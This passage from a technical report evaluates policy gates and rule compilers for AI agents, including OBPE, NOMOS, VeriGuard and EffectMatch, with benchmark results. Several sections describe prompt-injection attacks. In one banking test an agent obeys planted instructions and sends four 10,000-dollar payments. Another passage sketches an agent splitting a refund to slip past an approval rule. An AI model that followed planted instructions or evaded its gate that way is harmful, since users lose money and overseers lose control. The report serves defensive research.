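| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Request fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

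The prompt made the agents much less likely to reveal protected values in their answers, but it hardly changed what they read or did. An agent had usually seen a protected value by the time it decided not to mention it.

The fall from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent weights every trial equally, so a scenario group with 12 tasks counts 12 times as much as a group with one. If each group counts equally, OBPE prevented failures in 41.2 per cent of trials, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. This is the better estimate, because tasks in the same group are variations on one situation and so are not independent evidence.

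### Why fulfilled requests fell while safe work rose

OBPE reduced the share of fulfilled requests by 18 points and still raised the share of safe and useful completions. Both can be true because a request counts as fulfilled if the agent did what the user asked, even when the policy forbade it. To count as safe and useful, the agent must do the permitted work without any of the three failures. It must also call the expected tools and not reveal a protected fact in other words. Out of every 100 requests, the results were roughly:

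| | Fulfilled | Of these, safe and useful | Fulfilled in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 79 | 22 | 57 |
| Rules in the prompt and OBPE | 61 | 59 | 2 |

Many completions moved from the last column to the middle one because OBPE removed the protected data before the agent read the record.

OBPE refused the requested operation in ten of the 71 tasks and held it for approval in two. No agent could fulfil these twelve requests, because the grading still required the operation to be carried out. Agents fulfilled 71.7 per cent of requests in the 54 tasks where OBPE narrowed the request or the response, and 90.0 per cent in the five where it changed neither.

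When each scenario group counts equally, the gain in safe and useful completions is 21.8 points, with an interval of 9.5 to 35.2. With GPT-5 as a second grading model, the gain was 19.1 points. The benefit therefore seems real, but its size depends on the choice of tasks. Millstone and colleagues picked tasks that would nearly always require the policy to intervene, whereas most of a company's calls may need no intervention. The five tasks that needed none are far too few to show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

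### How much each layer of OBPE adds

Adding OBPE's controls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 one layer at a time shows where the protection comes from:

| Controls | Trials without a failure | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse calls, narrow queries, filter records | 46.7% | 21.8% |
| Also remove fields | 69.4% | 37.6% |
| Also mask fields and restrict changes | 88.6% | 51.9% |
| Also mask patterns in free text | 100.0% | 63.0% |

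With the prompt rules alone, Sonnet avoided failure in 38.1 per cent of trials, so the first layer helped only a little. In most of the failures in this test, an agent read a permitted record that contained something it shouldn't see. A gate that can only allow or refuse calls would probably do better in a test of payments and cancellations.

The result also held in 20 tasks where another model played an attacker who could adapt to the agent's replies. Failures fell from 74.9 per cent of completed runs to 0.9 per cent. Across all the trials with the full set of controls, four answers contained a protected email address that OBPE had withheld. The agents had worked it out from a visible name and the company's usual address format.

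Millstone and colleagues disclose faults in their experiment. A bug in the imitation services affected 116 trials, but excluding those trials lowers the estimated reduction in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Another 39 trials never finished. If all the missing results in the main comparison had been unfavorable to OBPE, the reduction would be 33.8 points.

OBPE's performance with real services is harder to predict. The same team wrote the tasks, the policies and the connectors, and the connectors had a description of the form of every response. But Millstone and colleagues cite a survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, in which only 234 tools declared the form of their output. Somebody would have to write and maintain that description for the others.

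### Does the form of the rules matter?

These trials compare a gate with no gate or with weaker safeguards, so they don't show that the rules have to be declarative. Reddy and colleagues wrote their checks as ordinary Python functions. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests this by expressing one policy in three forms: a logic program, a conventional program with risk scores and hand-written checks, and instructions to a language model. All three received the same facts about 16 tools, half of which were malicious versions of harmless ones.

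The policy had to classify a call, or a series of calls, as acceptable or not for a given task. All three full versions got all 20 scenarios right. Performance fell substantially without the rules on combinations of calls and on tools with undeclared behavior, so in this test what the rules covered mattered more than their form.

Twenty scenarios are too few to reveal small differences, however. A method that makes mistakes in 14 per cent of cases would still get 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. The scenarios also tested only the decisions, with no agent trying to finish a task. Deciding which tools to admit was harder. The logic program classified at most 14 of the 16 tools correctly, and it rejected more of the harmless ones when it was given facts from their source code.

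A logic program gives the same answer each time and can show which rule produced it. A language model may be less consistent, and its performance depends on which model a company can run. *NOMOS* (2026) tested both methods on working agents, and a locally run judge model scored 16 points lower than a rule gate on pass^5.

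## Experiments on turning written policy into rules

In many of these trials, researchers wrote the rules by hand, but a company's policy is usually a prose document that someone has to turn into rules. Colorado's programmers got more than 900 rules wrong when they did this. Several teams have now used language models for the conversion.

A drafted rule can fail in three ways. It may be malformed, for example by naming a tool the shop doesn't have. It may be well formed but unable to work, like a rule that requires a manager's approval before the agent can use the tool for requesting approval. Or it may run without errors but mean something different from the policy, for example by counting 30 days from the order instead of from the delivery.

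### How NOMOS compiles a policy

Yu, Kim and Choi, of the company Corners, measured how often the second kind of failure occurs. Their compiler, described in *NOMOS* (October 2026), turns a policy document into rules for a gate in four passes:

1. Parse: a program splits the document into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. Extract: a language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It does this five times, because its output varies.
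3. Resolve: ordinary code checks every candidate, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and drops those that appear in only a minority of the five runs.
4. Materialize: a program writes the surviving rules to a file, each with the policy sentence behind it, and lists every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a model, and the team chose one small enough to run on a company's own machines (gemma-4-26B).

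The model has to pick each rule's condition from a closed list that people prepare beforehand. The list has 34 conditions, such as "the cabin is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed", and covers three kinds of business. For each condition, people also supply the code that evaluates it, the tools that can satisfy it, and the tool arguments it reads. The condition determines whether the rule is a prohibition or a requirement. When an earlier version let the model write conditions freely, some rules came out reversed and blocked exactly what the policy permitted. The closed list stopped this. But a clause whose condition is missing from the list cannot become a rule, so people still do part of the translation.

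### Rules that could never work

The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID through an email address or a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up the user ID. A gate enforcing that rule would have stopped every conversation. The compiler had a list of which tools satisfy the condition, so it could remove those two from the rule without interpreting the policy's wording.

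The other checks also compare names in the rule with names in the tools' descriptions:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | No authentication tools before authentication | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading | Customer must approve a flight status check | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument the tool lacks | Insurance condition on the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
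| No tool can satisfy the condition | Authentication required where no tool performs it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | Compensation rule applied to all tools | 11 | 2 |
| Candidates with a defect | | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

No candidate was rejected for naming a tool that didn't exist, so a check on form alone would have missed these defects. The percentages count candidates from all five runs, so a mistake the model repeats is counted each time. After merging duplicates, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules.

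The team also froze a separate set of candidates and ran the third pass on them with its checks off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. With the checks on, all the remaining rules could function.

A stronger, unnamed frontier model made the same kinds of errors. Of its 91 candidate rules for the airline tools, six referred to an argument that their tool did not take. Another rule required authentication for all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call, because none of the tools can authenticate anyone. Better models may make fewer such errors, but the checks take milliseconds, so there is little reason to leave them out.

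The checks test each rule separately for this fault, so two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool the other needs.

A faulty rule can also fail to fire. In AgentDojo's tests with a Slack workspace, one compiled rule prohibited sending to unknown recipients. It checked an argument called "recipient", which several of the tools did not have, so it never fired on those tools. Of 105 attacks, 15 succeeded, all through those tools. An extra check found the mismatch and substituted a broader rule against any target that the user had not named. No attacks then succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. Without a gate, it was 90.5 per cent. The broader rule also blocked the many ordinary Slack tasks that involve posting to a channel or opening a link that the agent finds along the way.

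### Fewer violations, with some clauses missing

The team then ran τ²-bench with and without the compiled rules. It counted violations using separate hand-written rules instead of the gate's own, with 16 for the airline and 11 for retail.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
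| Same, if one "yes" covers several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Trials completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The third row matters because both policies require the customer's consent before a change, and many violations were second changes made on a single "yes". If one "yes" is read more leniently as covering both changes, the retail gain in the last row almost disappears, but the airline gain remains.

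The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, which refused 226 attempts. Its average success rate still rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent, so it did not look safe merely by doing nothing. A difference of that size could be due to chance, but the improvement was clearer in the share of tasks it completed two, three or four times in a row. Retail success hardly changed. With Llama 3.3 70B as the airline agent, the same ten rules cut violations from 86.9 to 7.1 per cent, but that agent made only 28 changes with the gate.

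The retail figures also show how much a violation rate depends on the rules used to count violations. The first hand-written set had nine retail rules and gave a rate of 3.3 per cent with the gate. An audit then found two clauses missing from the set, on refunds to the wrong card and on exchanging an item for itself. Adding them raised the rate to 6.9 per cent, although the agent's actions hadn't changed. The compiled rules also lacked both clauses, and a gate that allows calls by default doesn't enforce a clause that the compiler misses. This accounts for 21 of the 40 remaining violations. The compiler had produced candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the 12 in the retail policy.

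The team found no sign that automatic compilation was worse than writing the rules by hand. Airline agents succeeded in 47.6 per cent of trials with the compiled rules, 42.8 per cent with the hand-written rules and 46.4 per cent with the frontier model's rules. Fifty tasks are too few to show that the three sets of rules are equally good.

### A policy for the company or for each request

Progent, the system that has a model write a new list of permitted calls for every task, takes its rules from the user's request instead of a company document. *NOMOS* includes a rerun of Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the same small model driving the agent and writing Progent's lists:

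| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from two tasks, including a request to pay a bill "like last month". The request did not name an account, so a list based on it could not identify the right one, and the attacker's account got through. The compiled rule allows payments only to people whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history, however the user phrases the request. Like FORGE's rules on destinations, it can also block a genuine payment, in this case for a bill whose account number appears only in the bill itself.

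The rerun is useful evidence, but the makers of the rival system ran it. They wrote the bank's policy themselves, since AgentDojo has none, and revised it once after seeing how it affected tasks without an attack. They could rerun only Progent's automatic version, because its public code includes no hand-written policies. With 16 tasks, the difference in tasks completed without an attack could be due to chance. An attack success rate of zero also doesn't account for all harm. In eight of the 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an unrequested payment to somebody already in the history, which the rule permits.

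### Precision and recall

A guard can refuse a call that the policy allows or let through one that it forbids, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these errors. Precision is the share of the guard's refusals that were correct. Recall is the share of forbidden calls that it refused. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 50 of which the policy forbids, and the guard refuses 60, including 45 of the forbidden ones. Its precision is 45/60, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 45/50, or 90 per cent. Fifteen customers wrongly go without a refund, and the shop pays five refunds that it shouldn't.

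Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for the same three kinds of agent that they had tested with hand-written rules. For the robot, they report a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent, but these labels are probably swapped. The paper describes 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. The team gave the model 25 of its 250 hazardous tasks as examples, leaving 225 for the test, and 215 of 225 is 95.56 per cent. The other figure would fit precision if the rules had also refused 88 safe tasks, because 215 of 303 is 70.96 per cent. The paper doesn't give the number of safe tasks refused, so this is only an inference.

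If it is right, the machine-written rules missed few hazards, but about three in ten of their refusals were mistakes. In one of the team's examples, the model turned a vague guideline about not pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results" into a rule that banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a houseplant. Other rules were too narrow. One did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat, and the rules on deleting important files tended to cover only the files named in the examples. For the self-driving car, the machine-written rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, whereas the hand-written ones had worked in all eight.

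Precision also depends on how common forbidden calls are. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tested generated guards on a benchmark that bars some users from some website actions. With GPT-4o, the system had 91.3 per cent precision and 99.0 per cent recall. Hard-coded rules from an earlier project had 95.1 per cent precision but only 58.0 per cent recall. The published accuracy figures imply that about half of the test cases were violations. If only one call in a hundred were forbidden, a guard with the same error rates would wrongly refuse about nine permitted calls for each forbidden one it caught, so its precision would be around 10 per cent. A company should therefore estimate precision from its own mix of calls.

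### Tests and proofs that share the rule's mistakes

Other systems let the model write code, which can express more than a choice from a closed list but is harder to check. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM pipeline in which a model first matches each passage of the policy to the tools it concerns. The model then invents requests that comply with the policy and requests that break it, and turns them into tests. Finally, it writes a guard for each tool and revises the code until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

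These tests can catch a guard that crashes or refuses everything. But if the model misreads a sentence, it will probably write a test with the same misreading. The researchers therefore scored the guards on 61 more tests they wrote themselves. The best guards passed 82 per cent on average when people matched the passages to the tools, and 75 per cent when a model did. Matching was a weak point, because the best model overall found only 77 per cent of the relevant passages, and its results got worse when the document contained irrelevant policies.

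Imperfect guards still raised the agent's success rate from 45.0 to 68.5 per cent in 22 airline tasks where the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Zwerdling and colleagues write that a guard can see the conversation, but *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents a competing system, objects that the generated guards have no access to the conversation's history. Without that history, a guard could not tell whether the customer had agreed to a cancellation.

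VeriGuard adds a proof. From a request in plain language, a model writes both a policy function in Python and a contract for it. The contract has preconditions C₁, which must hold before the function p runs, and postconditions C₂, which must hold afterwards:

{C₁} p {C₂}

For the shop, a postcondition might be that the answer is "deny" whenever more than 60 days have passed. A verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function always meets its contract. If it can't, the model gets the error and revises the code or the contract. Before this, the system asks the user about ambiguities in the request, or picks the most plausible reading if nobody is available.

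The proof covers many more inputs than tests could, but it has two gaps. First, the same kind of model writes the function and the contract, so both can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to confirm that the contract reflects the user's intent. Second, a language model fills in the function's arguments when the agent is running. If it reads 75 days as 15, the proven function will return the wrong decision.

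As the team switched on components one at a time, attack success fell to zero before they added formal verification, so their attack tests can't show how much the proof itself adds. A language model that judged policy compliance directly also reduced attack success to zero, although agents completed fewer tasks with that judge.

### Valid Cedar that grants the wrong access

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), one language model drafts Cedar policies and revises them after two critics review them. The "hard critic", made of Cedar's own tools, checks for syntax errors, schema mismatches, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The "soft critic", another language model, compares the policies with the original text.

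Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had written guardrails by hand for 23 of the rules, and the generated policies covered more. In recorded runs where the agent tried to change a record, the policies blocked 94 to 100 per cent. The rate was just as high for ordinary tasks as for adversarial ones, so although the team treats it as a sign of broad coverage, a gate with these policies would have interrupted nearly every run that involved a change. Some of those refusals may be right, since the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation first. The experiment did not measure whether an agent could recover and finish its work. The team warns that developers switch off protections that get in the way too much.

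Zhou and colleagues compared how often models wrote valid policies with how often those policies were correct. On 375 test scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so every time, but only 33.6 and 30.7 per cent of their policies, respectively, passed every check on meaning. These checks test whether a policy allows everything it must, allows nothing beyond a set limit, and keeps each normal task possible.

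One of the scenarios shows how such an error arises. A company lets its finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have been approved, unless the request comes from the company network. A natural way to write this exception is to add a separate permit for requests from the network. Cedar accepts it, but each permit works on its own, so managers on the network can now also pay outside business hours.

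The same team trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write Cedar. Training on 4,386 correct examples brought its success rate to 42.9 per cent, and reinforcement learning based on the failed checks raised it to 46.9. Feedback at the time of writing helped more. The model trained only on examples reached 64.0 per cent when it could see which checks its policy had failed, often with an example of a request that the policy decided wrongly. Telling it only that it had failed added two points to its original 42.9.

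The best result came from a narrower task, in which the model was trained further on 1,024 cases from one invented organisation and then wrote correct policies for 243 of 256 new combinations of that organisation's rules. A company whose vocabulary rarely changes might get similar results, but it would first need about a thousand cases with reliable answers. The same pipeline generated the checks for both training and grading, so the model may partly have learned that pipeline's interpretation of ambiguous sentences.

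### Where a person still has to read

Each method settles something different about a rule, and each takes something for granted:

| Check | What it can establish | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, type and schema checks | The rule is well formed | That the schema has the right vocabulary |
| NOMOS's checks on tools and arguments | A single rule can operate | The tables of conditions, tools and arguments |
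| Generated tests | The guard runs and gives the expected answers in those cases | That the expected answers are right |
| Proof against a contract | The code meets the contract | The contract and the facts supplied |
| Cedar ceilings and floors | Access stays within the stated limits | That the limits express the policy |
| Review by a judge model | Meaning, but without a guarantee | The judge's own reading |

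A person therefore has to read whatever the last automatic check relies on but does not test. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) moves that reading to the start and divides it into small pieces. A model first proposes the vocabulary, a map of which requests each source sentence restricts, and one short condition per sentence. A reviewer, either a person or another model, sees each piece beside its source and approves it. A program calculates the ceilings and floors from the approved pieces, and a model then writes a policy and revises it until it passes.

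On 200 cases with independently prepared answers, 89.0 per cent of AutoCedar's policies allowed exactly the right requests, compared with 66.0 per cent when the same model wrote the policy directly. In a harder test based on documents from healthcare, education and conference management, AutoCedar decided 268 of 316 requests correctly, compared with 109 for policies written directly. Most of the 48 requests it failed on could not be expressed in its vocabulary.

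The vocabulary needs particular attention. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician's policy allows band members to download the tracks of a new album. If the vocabulary gives each user a role, such as "band member", then members of any band can download the album. They point out that no later check can detect this mistake, because every later check uses the same vocabulary. A correct vocabulary links each album to its band and each band to its members.

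A reviewer who compares a rule only with its source sentence may still miss an error. The airline policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, and NOMOS turned this into a ban on using the flight-update tool for such bookings. The rule seems to match the sentence, but it also blocks cabin changes, which require the same tool and which another clause allows even in basic economy. The team's hand-written rule for counting violations contained the same mistake, so a reviewer needs to know what else the tool does and what the rest of the policy says about it. The team found the error when it examined a sample of individual refusals. All 15 of the rule's refusals in that sample concerned changes of cabin alone, and at least four of those changes were legitimate.

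## Replaying rules over recorded behaviour

The *NOMOS* team found the mistake about cabin changes by running its compiled rules over recorded conversations and checking individual refusals. BRMS vendors have long sold the two functions this requires, audit logs and impact simulation. Both are useful for an agent's gate, but a recording cannot show how the agent would react when the gate refuses a call.

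### What a BRMS records

IBM's ODM writes an execution trace for each decision. According to IBM's *Execution trace API*, a trace can hold the input values, the rules that ran and their order, the exact version of the rule set, and the data in the engine's working memory. IBM deprecated the Decision Warehouse, ODM's trace store, in version 9.0.0, according to *Task 6*, an IBM monitoring tutorial. Firms that rely on it will need another place to keep old decisions.

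Real logs often hold less than this. IBM's *Enabling ruleset execution monitoring* explains that someone has to switch tracing on for each rule set, and administrators can filter out some of the data to make the system faster. In *Decision Trace with Java XOM ruleapp*, a post on IBM's user forum, Ibis (2025) asked why traces had stopped showing any input or output data after a move to a Java data model and listed only the names of some objects. Another user replied that the software could not convert the Java data into a form it could display. Such a trace would show that a rule fired on a loan application but not what the application contained. A firm might not notice the missing data until a customer disputes a decision, so it should try to reproduce a few decisions from the log as soon as it turns logging on.

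A list of the rules that fired also doesn't show why another rule didn't. According to IBM's *Execution trace for execution Java API*, another of the company's decision engines can optionally list the rules that did not run. That would help with the lost fraud flag from the first section, where the gate paid a refund because a prohibition did not fire.

### What a gate's log needs

A log entry is complete if somebody can put its facts through the same version of the rules and get the same decision. For the 80-dollar kettle, the entry would contain:

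| Part of the entry | Kettle refund | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The call | issue_refund, order number, 80 dollars | Nobody can see what the agent asked for |
| The facts and their sources | Amount 80, from the model; days 10, from the shop's records | Nobody can re-run the decision or trace a wrong fact |
| Version of the rules | Version 12 | An auditor may apply today's table to an old decision |
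| The rule that fired | R1 | A rule's decision looks the same as the default's |
| The outcome | Allow | Nobody can check that the gate applied the rule |

Rules that depend on history need more information in the entry. If the shop limits each customer's refunds to 500 dollars a day, the entry must include the customer's total at that moment. It must also include the connector's version, because a new version might count the days differently and turn the same call into different facts.

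Testing a new rule on old entries can require information that nobody recorded. If the refund manager adds a column for product recalls, none of the old entries will have a value for it. To fill in the column correctly, she would need the date of each recall. If she used only the current recall list, a heater that the shop recalled in March would count as recalled in January too.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

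European law will require logs for some AI systems, though in much less detail. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the provider and the organisation using the system need for monitoring it. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. It doesn't mention rule versions or the facts behind a decision. A log without them could probably satisfy the wording of Article 12 but would be useless for a replay, although a regulator might expect them under the general duty of traceability.

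The requirement does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for employment decisions and credit assessment. The rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management.

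Organisations that use high-risk systems must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. The log of a decision made in January would still be available for a complaint in March. These rules would probably apply to an agent that assesses people's credit, but probably not to the shop's refund agent.

### Running a changed rule over old cases

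To run a simulation in ODM, a user supplies a file of cases, each with all the data the rules need, and chooses the figures to calculate. IBM's *Workflow to create and run simulations* gives the example of totalling the loan amounts an application handles. A user can run the old rules and the new ones on the same file and compare the two reports side by side. Unlike a test, a simulation has no expected answers, so the user has to judge whether a change in the figures is an improvement.

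The cases can be real or invented. *Connecting IBM Business Automation Insight historical events with IBM Operational Decision Manager*, a guide by the consultancy Decide Soluciones, describes how to use real ones. A short program fetches logged decisions and converts their inputs back into loans and borrowers for the simulator, so the log must include those inputs.

Suppose the refund manager wants to raise the limit in R1 from 100 to 150 dollars and adjust R2 to match. Change-impact analysis can prove which refunds would no longer need a person. A replay of last quarter's requests might show 70 such refunds, worth 8,600 dollars. She should also look at some of the individual cases, because changes can cancel out in the totals. For example, if a new lending rule approves 50 loans that the old one refused and refuses 50 others of the same size, the total amount lent stays the same.

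FICO, another BRMS vendor, acknowledges in *Now introducing Decision Simulation* that simulation assumes recent data are a good enough guide to the future. That assumption is often reasonable for loans, at least until the economy changes.

### A rule that banned the call it should have allowed

The NOMOS team used replay to look for rules that refuse legitimate work. It took recordings of an agent without a gate, kept the runs in which the agent had completed its task, and calculated this for each rule and each tool the rule covers:

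refusal rate = calls the rule would have refused / all calls to that tool in successful runs

A rule is suspect for a tool if it would have refused at least 90 per cent of the calls to that tool in successful runs. This measure is rough, because a successful run can still contain a violation, but a rule that would have refused nearly all of those calls is probably wrong.

The clearest example is a telecom company's policy that requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The condition and the tool in the rule both existed, so the rule passed all the static checks. In the replay, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The compiler had also applied the same condition to the tool that resumes a customer's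 phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the line resumption tool.

The fault would have been serious, because 49 of the 96 successful runs included a payment request. However, this example doesn't show how many such faults a replay would find in general. The team set the threshold at 90 per cent instead of 100 because this rule had let two calls through.

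The rule about basic economy cabins stayed under the threshold, so the rate did not reveal its error. The team found it through a more laborious check, in which a judge model reviewed all 109 refusals from the successful airline and retail runs. The judge considered 57 of the refused calls permissible. In 48 of these, it disagreed with the gate about whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes. The recorded facts supported the gate in six of the other nine, and the remaining three were cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

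### What replay shows about coverage

Mondl and colleagues used replay to estimate how much of their medical policy the generated Cedar rules covered. Some of the recordings came from agents already working under the hand-written guardrails. Those runs violated none of the 23 rules behind the guardrails, yet the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of the 300 ordinary runs and 42 of the 49 adversarial ones.

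The Cedar rules probably cover more of the policy than the guardrails, but a block rate is a poor measure of coverage, since a single rule that refused everything would score 100 per cent. The number of times each rule fired is more informative. The rules on restating the patient's identity and on confirming a change fired 416 times each, while the rule on checking for allergies before prescribing fired three times. Of the 29 rules that fired at least once, only 15 came from the policy text, and a model had copied the other 14 from restrictions in existing tool software.

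A rule that never fires in a replay may be broken, or the recordings may contain no case for it. One of NOMOS's airline rules covered a tool for sending compensation certificates. The agent had never called that tool in a successful run, so the team reported no result for it, which is better than counting it as a pass.

### Agents react to a refusal

A loan application is complete before the lender applies its rules. Suppose a lender that allowed loans of up to five times income approved 180,000 dollars for an applicant who earned 40,000. If the lender replays the application with a limit of four times income, the result is a refusal. The stricter rule would have given the same decision at the time, because nothing in the application depended on the rule.

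An agent's call is one step in a longer process, and the next step depends on the gate's answer. Suppose the shop considers lowering the limit in R1 from 100 to 60 dollars, so that larger refunds go to a person. In a replay, the kettle refund changes from "allow" to "ask a person". With the new rule in force, the agent might do any of these things:

- It waits for a member of staff, as the manager intended.
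- It makes two refunds of 40 dollars, each of which matches R1, and the money goes out without approval.
- It offers store credit through a tool that no row covers, and the gate's default decides.
- It tells the customer that a refund is impossible and makes no further call.

The recording contains none of these steps, because the agent got its refund the first time. If a replay finds 200 such refunds, the manager knows that the new table would have held those 200 calls, but she cannot conclude that her staff will have 200 more cases to review.

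*NOMOS* reports figures for both replay and live use. In the replay of successful runs, the airline rules refused five of the six bookings and 31 of the 43 flight changes. These refusals did not predict live failures, as the agent's success rate did not fall when the gate was switched on. Most of the replay's refusals were for lack of fresh consent, and a live agent can ask the customer and try again. The telecom rule, by contrast, would have refused a payment request while the bill was overdue, whatever the agent did. A high refusal rate can therefore come from a rule that the agent can easily satisfy or from one that makes the task impossible.

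The agent's reaction to refusals also varies between models. Under the same ten rules, the airline agent made about a third as many changes as it did without a gate when it ran on the small gemma model, and about a fifteenth as many when it ran on Llama. (Llama also played the customer in its runs.) A company that switches models may therefore find that its agent handles refusals differently.

In a replay, refusals after the first are less reliable, because the replay continues with the recorded steps even though the agent would probably have done something else after being refused. A replay can also underestimate the effect of a looser rule. If the agent's prompt forbids requests for refunds above a certain limit, the log will contain few such requests, even if many customers wanted one.

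### Log-only use, staged release and live trials

The shop can learn more by running the new rules on current traffic without enforcing them. The gate still applies the old rules to each call, but it also records what the outcome would have been under the new ones. This log-only run uses current facts, including some missing from the old log, such as whether the shop has recalled a product. It would probably have exposed the telecom rule quickly. But the agent is never refused under the new rules, so the shop still can't see how it would react.

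Tests with simulated customers do show a reaction, and they put no real money at risk. The live results in *NOMOS* come from such tests. Their reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is, and a simulated customer may agree to things that a real one would dispute.

In a staged release, the shop would enforce the new table for a small share of customers, perhaps 5 per cent, and keep the old version ready. Staff could then read what the agent did after each refusal and would soon notice if it was splitting refunds. If the shop picks these customers at random, it can also compare them with the rest in a live trial. It should assign groups by customer rather than by conversation, because a customer may start a new conversation after a refusal.

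Such a trial needs many cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in task success from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about this many independent cases:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent takes about 1,100 customers in each group. Rare harms are harder to rule out. If none of the 1,100 customers under the new rules receives a fraudulent refund, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 370. Replay is worth doing first because it takes little effort and can remove the worst rules before they affect any customer.

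### What the log leaves out about the agent

A complete log entry records why the gate allowed a call, but not why the agent made it. In one of *NOMOS*'s banking tests, the user had only asked a question, but the agent followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in its data and sent four payments of 10,000 dollars each. The rules permitted the payments because the user had paid the recipient before. In the gate's log, they would look like four ordinary payments to a known recipient.

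An investigator would need the rest of the conversation, including the user's request and everything the agent had read. FORGE's graph of influences would narrow the search, but it can't show which message or document the model acted on. Keeping all this means storing more personal data than the gate needs for its decisions.

### Approved calls with effects nobody approved

The log can also omit what happened after the gate allowed a call. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe an agent that has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. When it does, a database trigger (code that runs automatically when a record changes) adds a notification that nobody approved. The call returns success, and a gate's log would show an approved call with the correct arguments.

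Their program, EffectMatch, compares the changes that the application approved (A) with the changes that actually occurred (E):

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification for invoice 4711}

EffectMatch runs the update inside a database transaction, which it keeps open while it collects all the changes. It makes the changes permanent only if its record of them is complete and E equals A. Here it would undo both changes and stop any later task that depends on the payment.

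Zhang and colleagues compared this with a rule that checks the database command itself. They used three public database tasks and ran each version three times:

| Outcome | Rule on the command | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct update accepted | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Update with a hidden extra write accepted | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Update with a missing row accepted | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Update with an altered value accepted | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

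The rule blocked all nine attempts in which the command itself contained an unapproved write, which it could check. The researchers planted the hidden faults, so the experiment doesn't show how common such effects are in real companies. In a larger test with 206 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 618 correct runs, but the researchers took the approved outcome from a saved correct run. In normal use, somebody has to specify that outcome in advance.

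That could be a lot of work for the shop. A refund may also deduct loyalty points, send an email and update the stock records, and the approval would have to include each of these effects that the check covers. A payment through an outside bank is even harder, because the shop usually cannot hold it open for inspection. If the bank's reply gets lost, EffectMatch marks the result as undetermined and blocks any automatic retry or dependent task until someone resolves it.

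## Experiments on cases the rule authors did not foresee

A replay tests rules only on past cases, but the shop's agent will eventually propose something that the people who wrote the refund table never considered. Researchers have tested several gates on such cases, and the results depend heavily on how a case falls outside the rules.

### Three requests the refund table cannot handle

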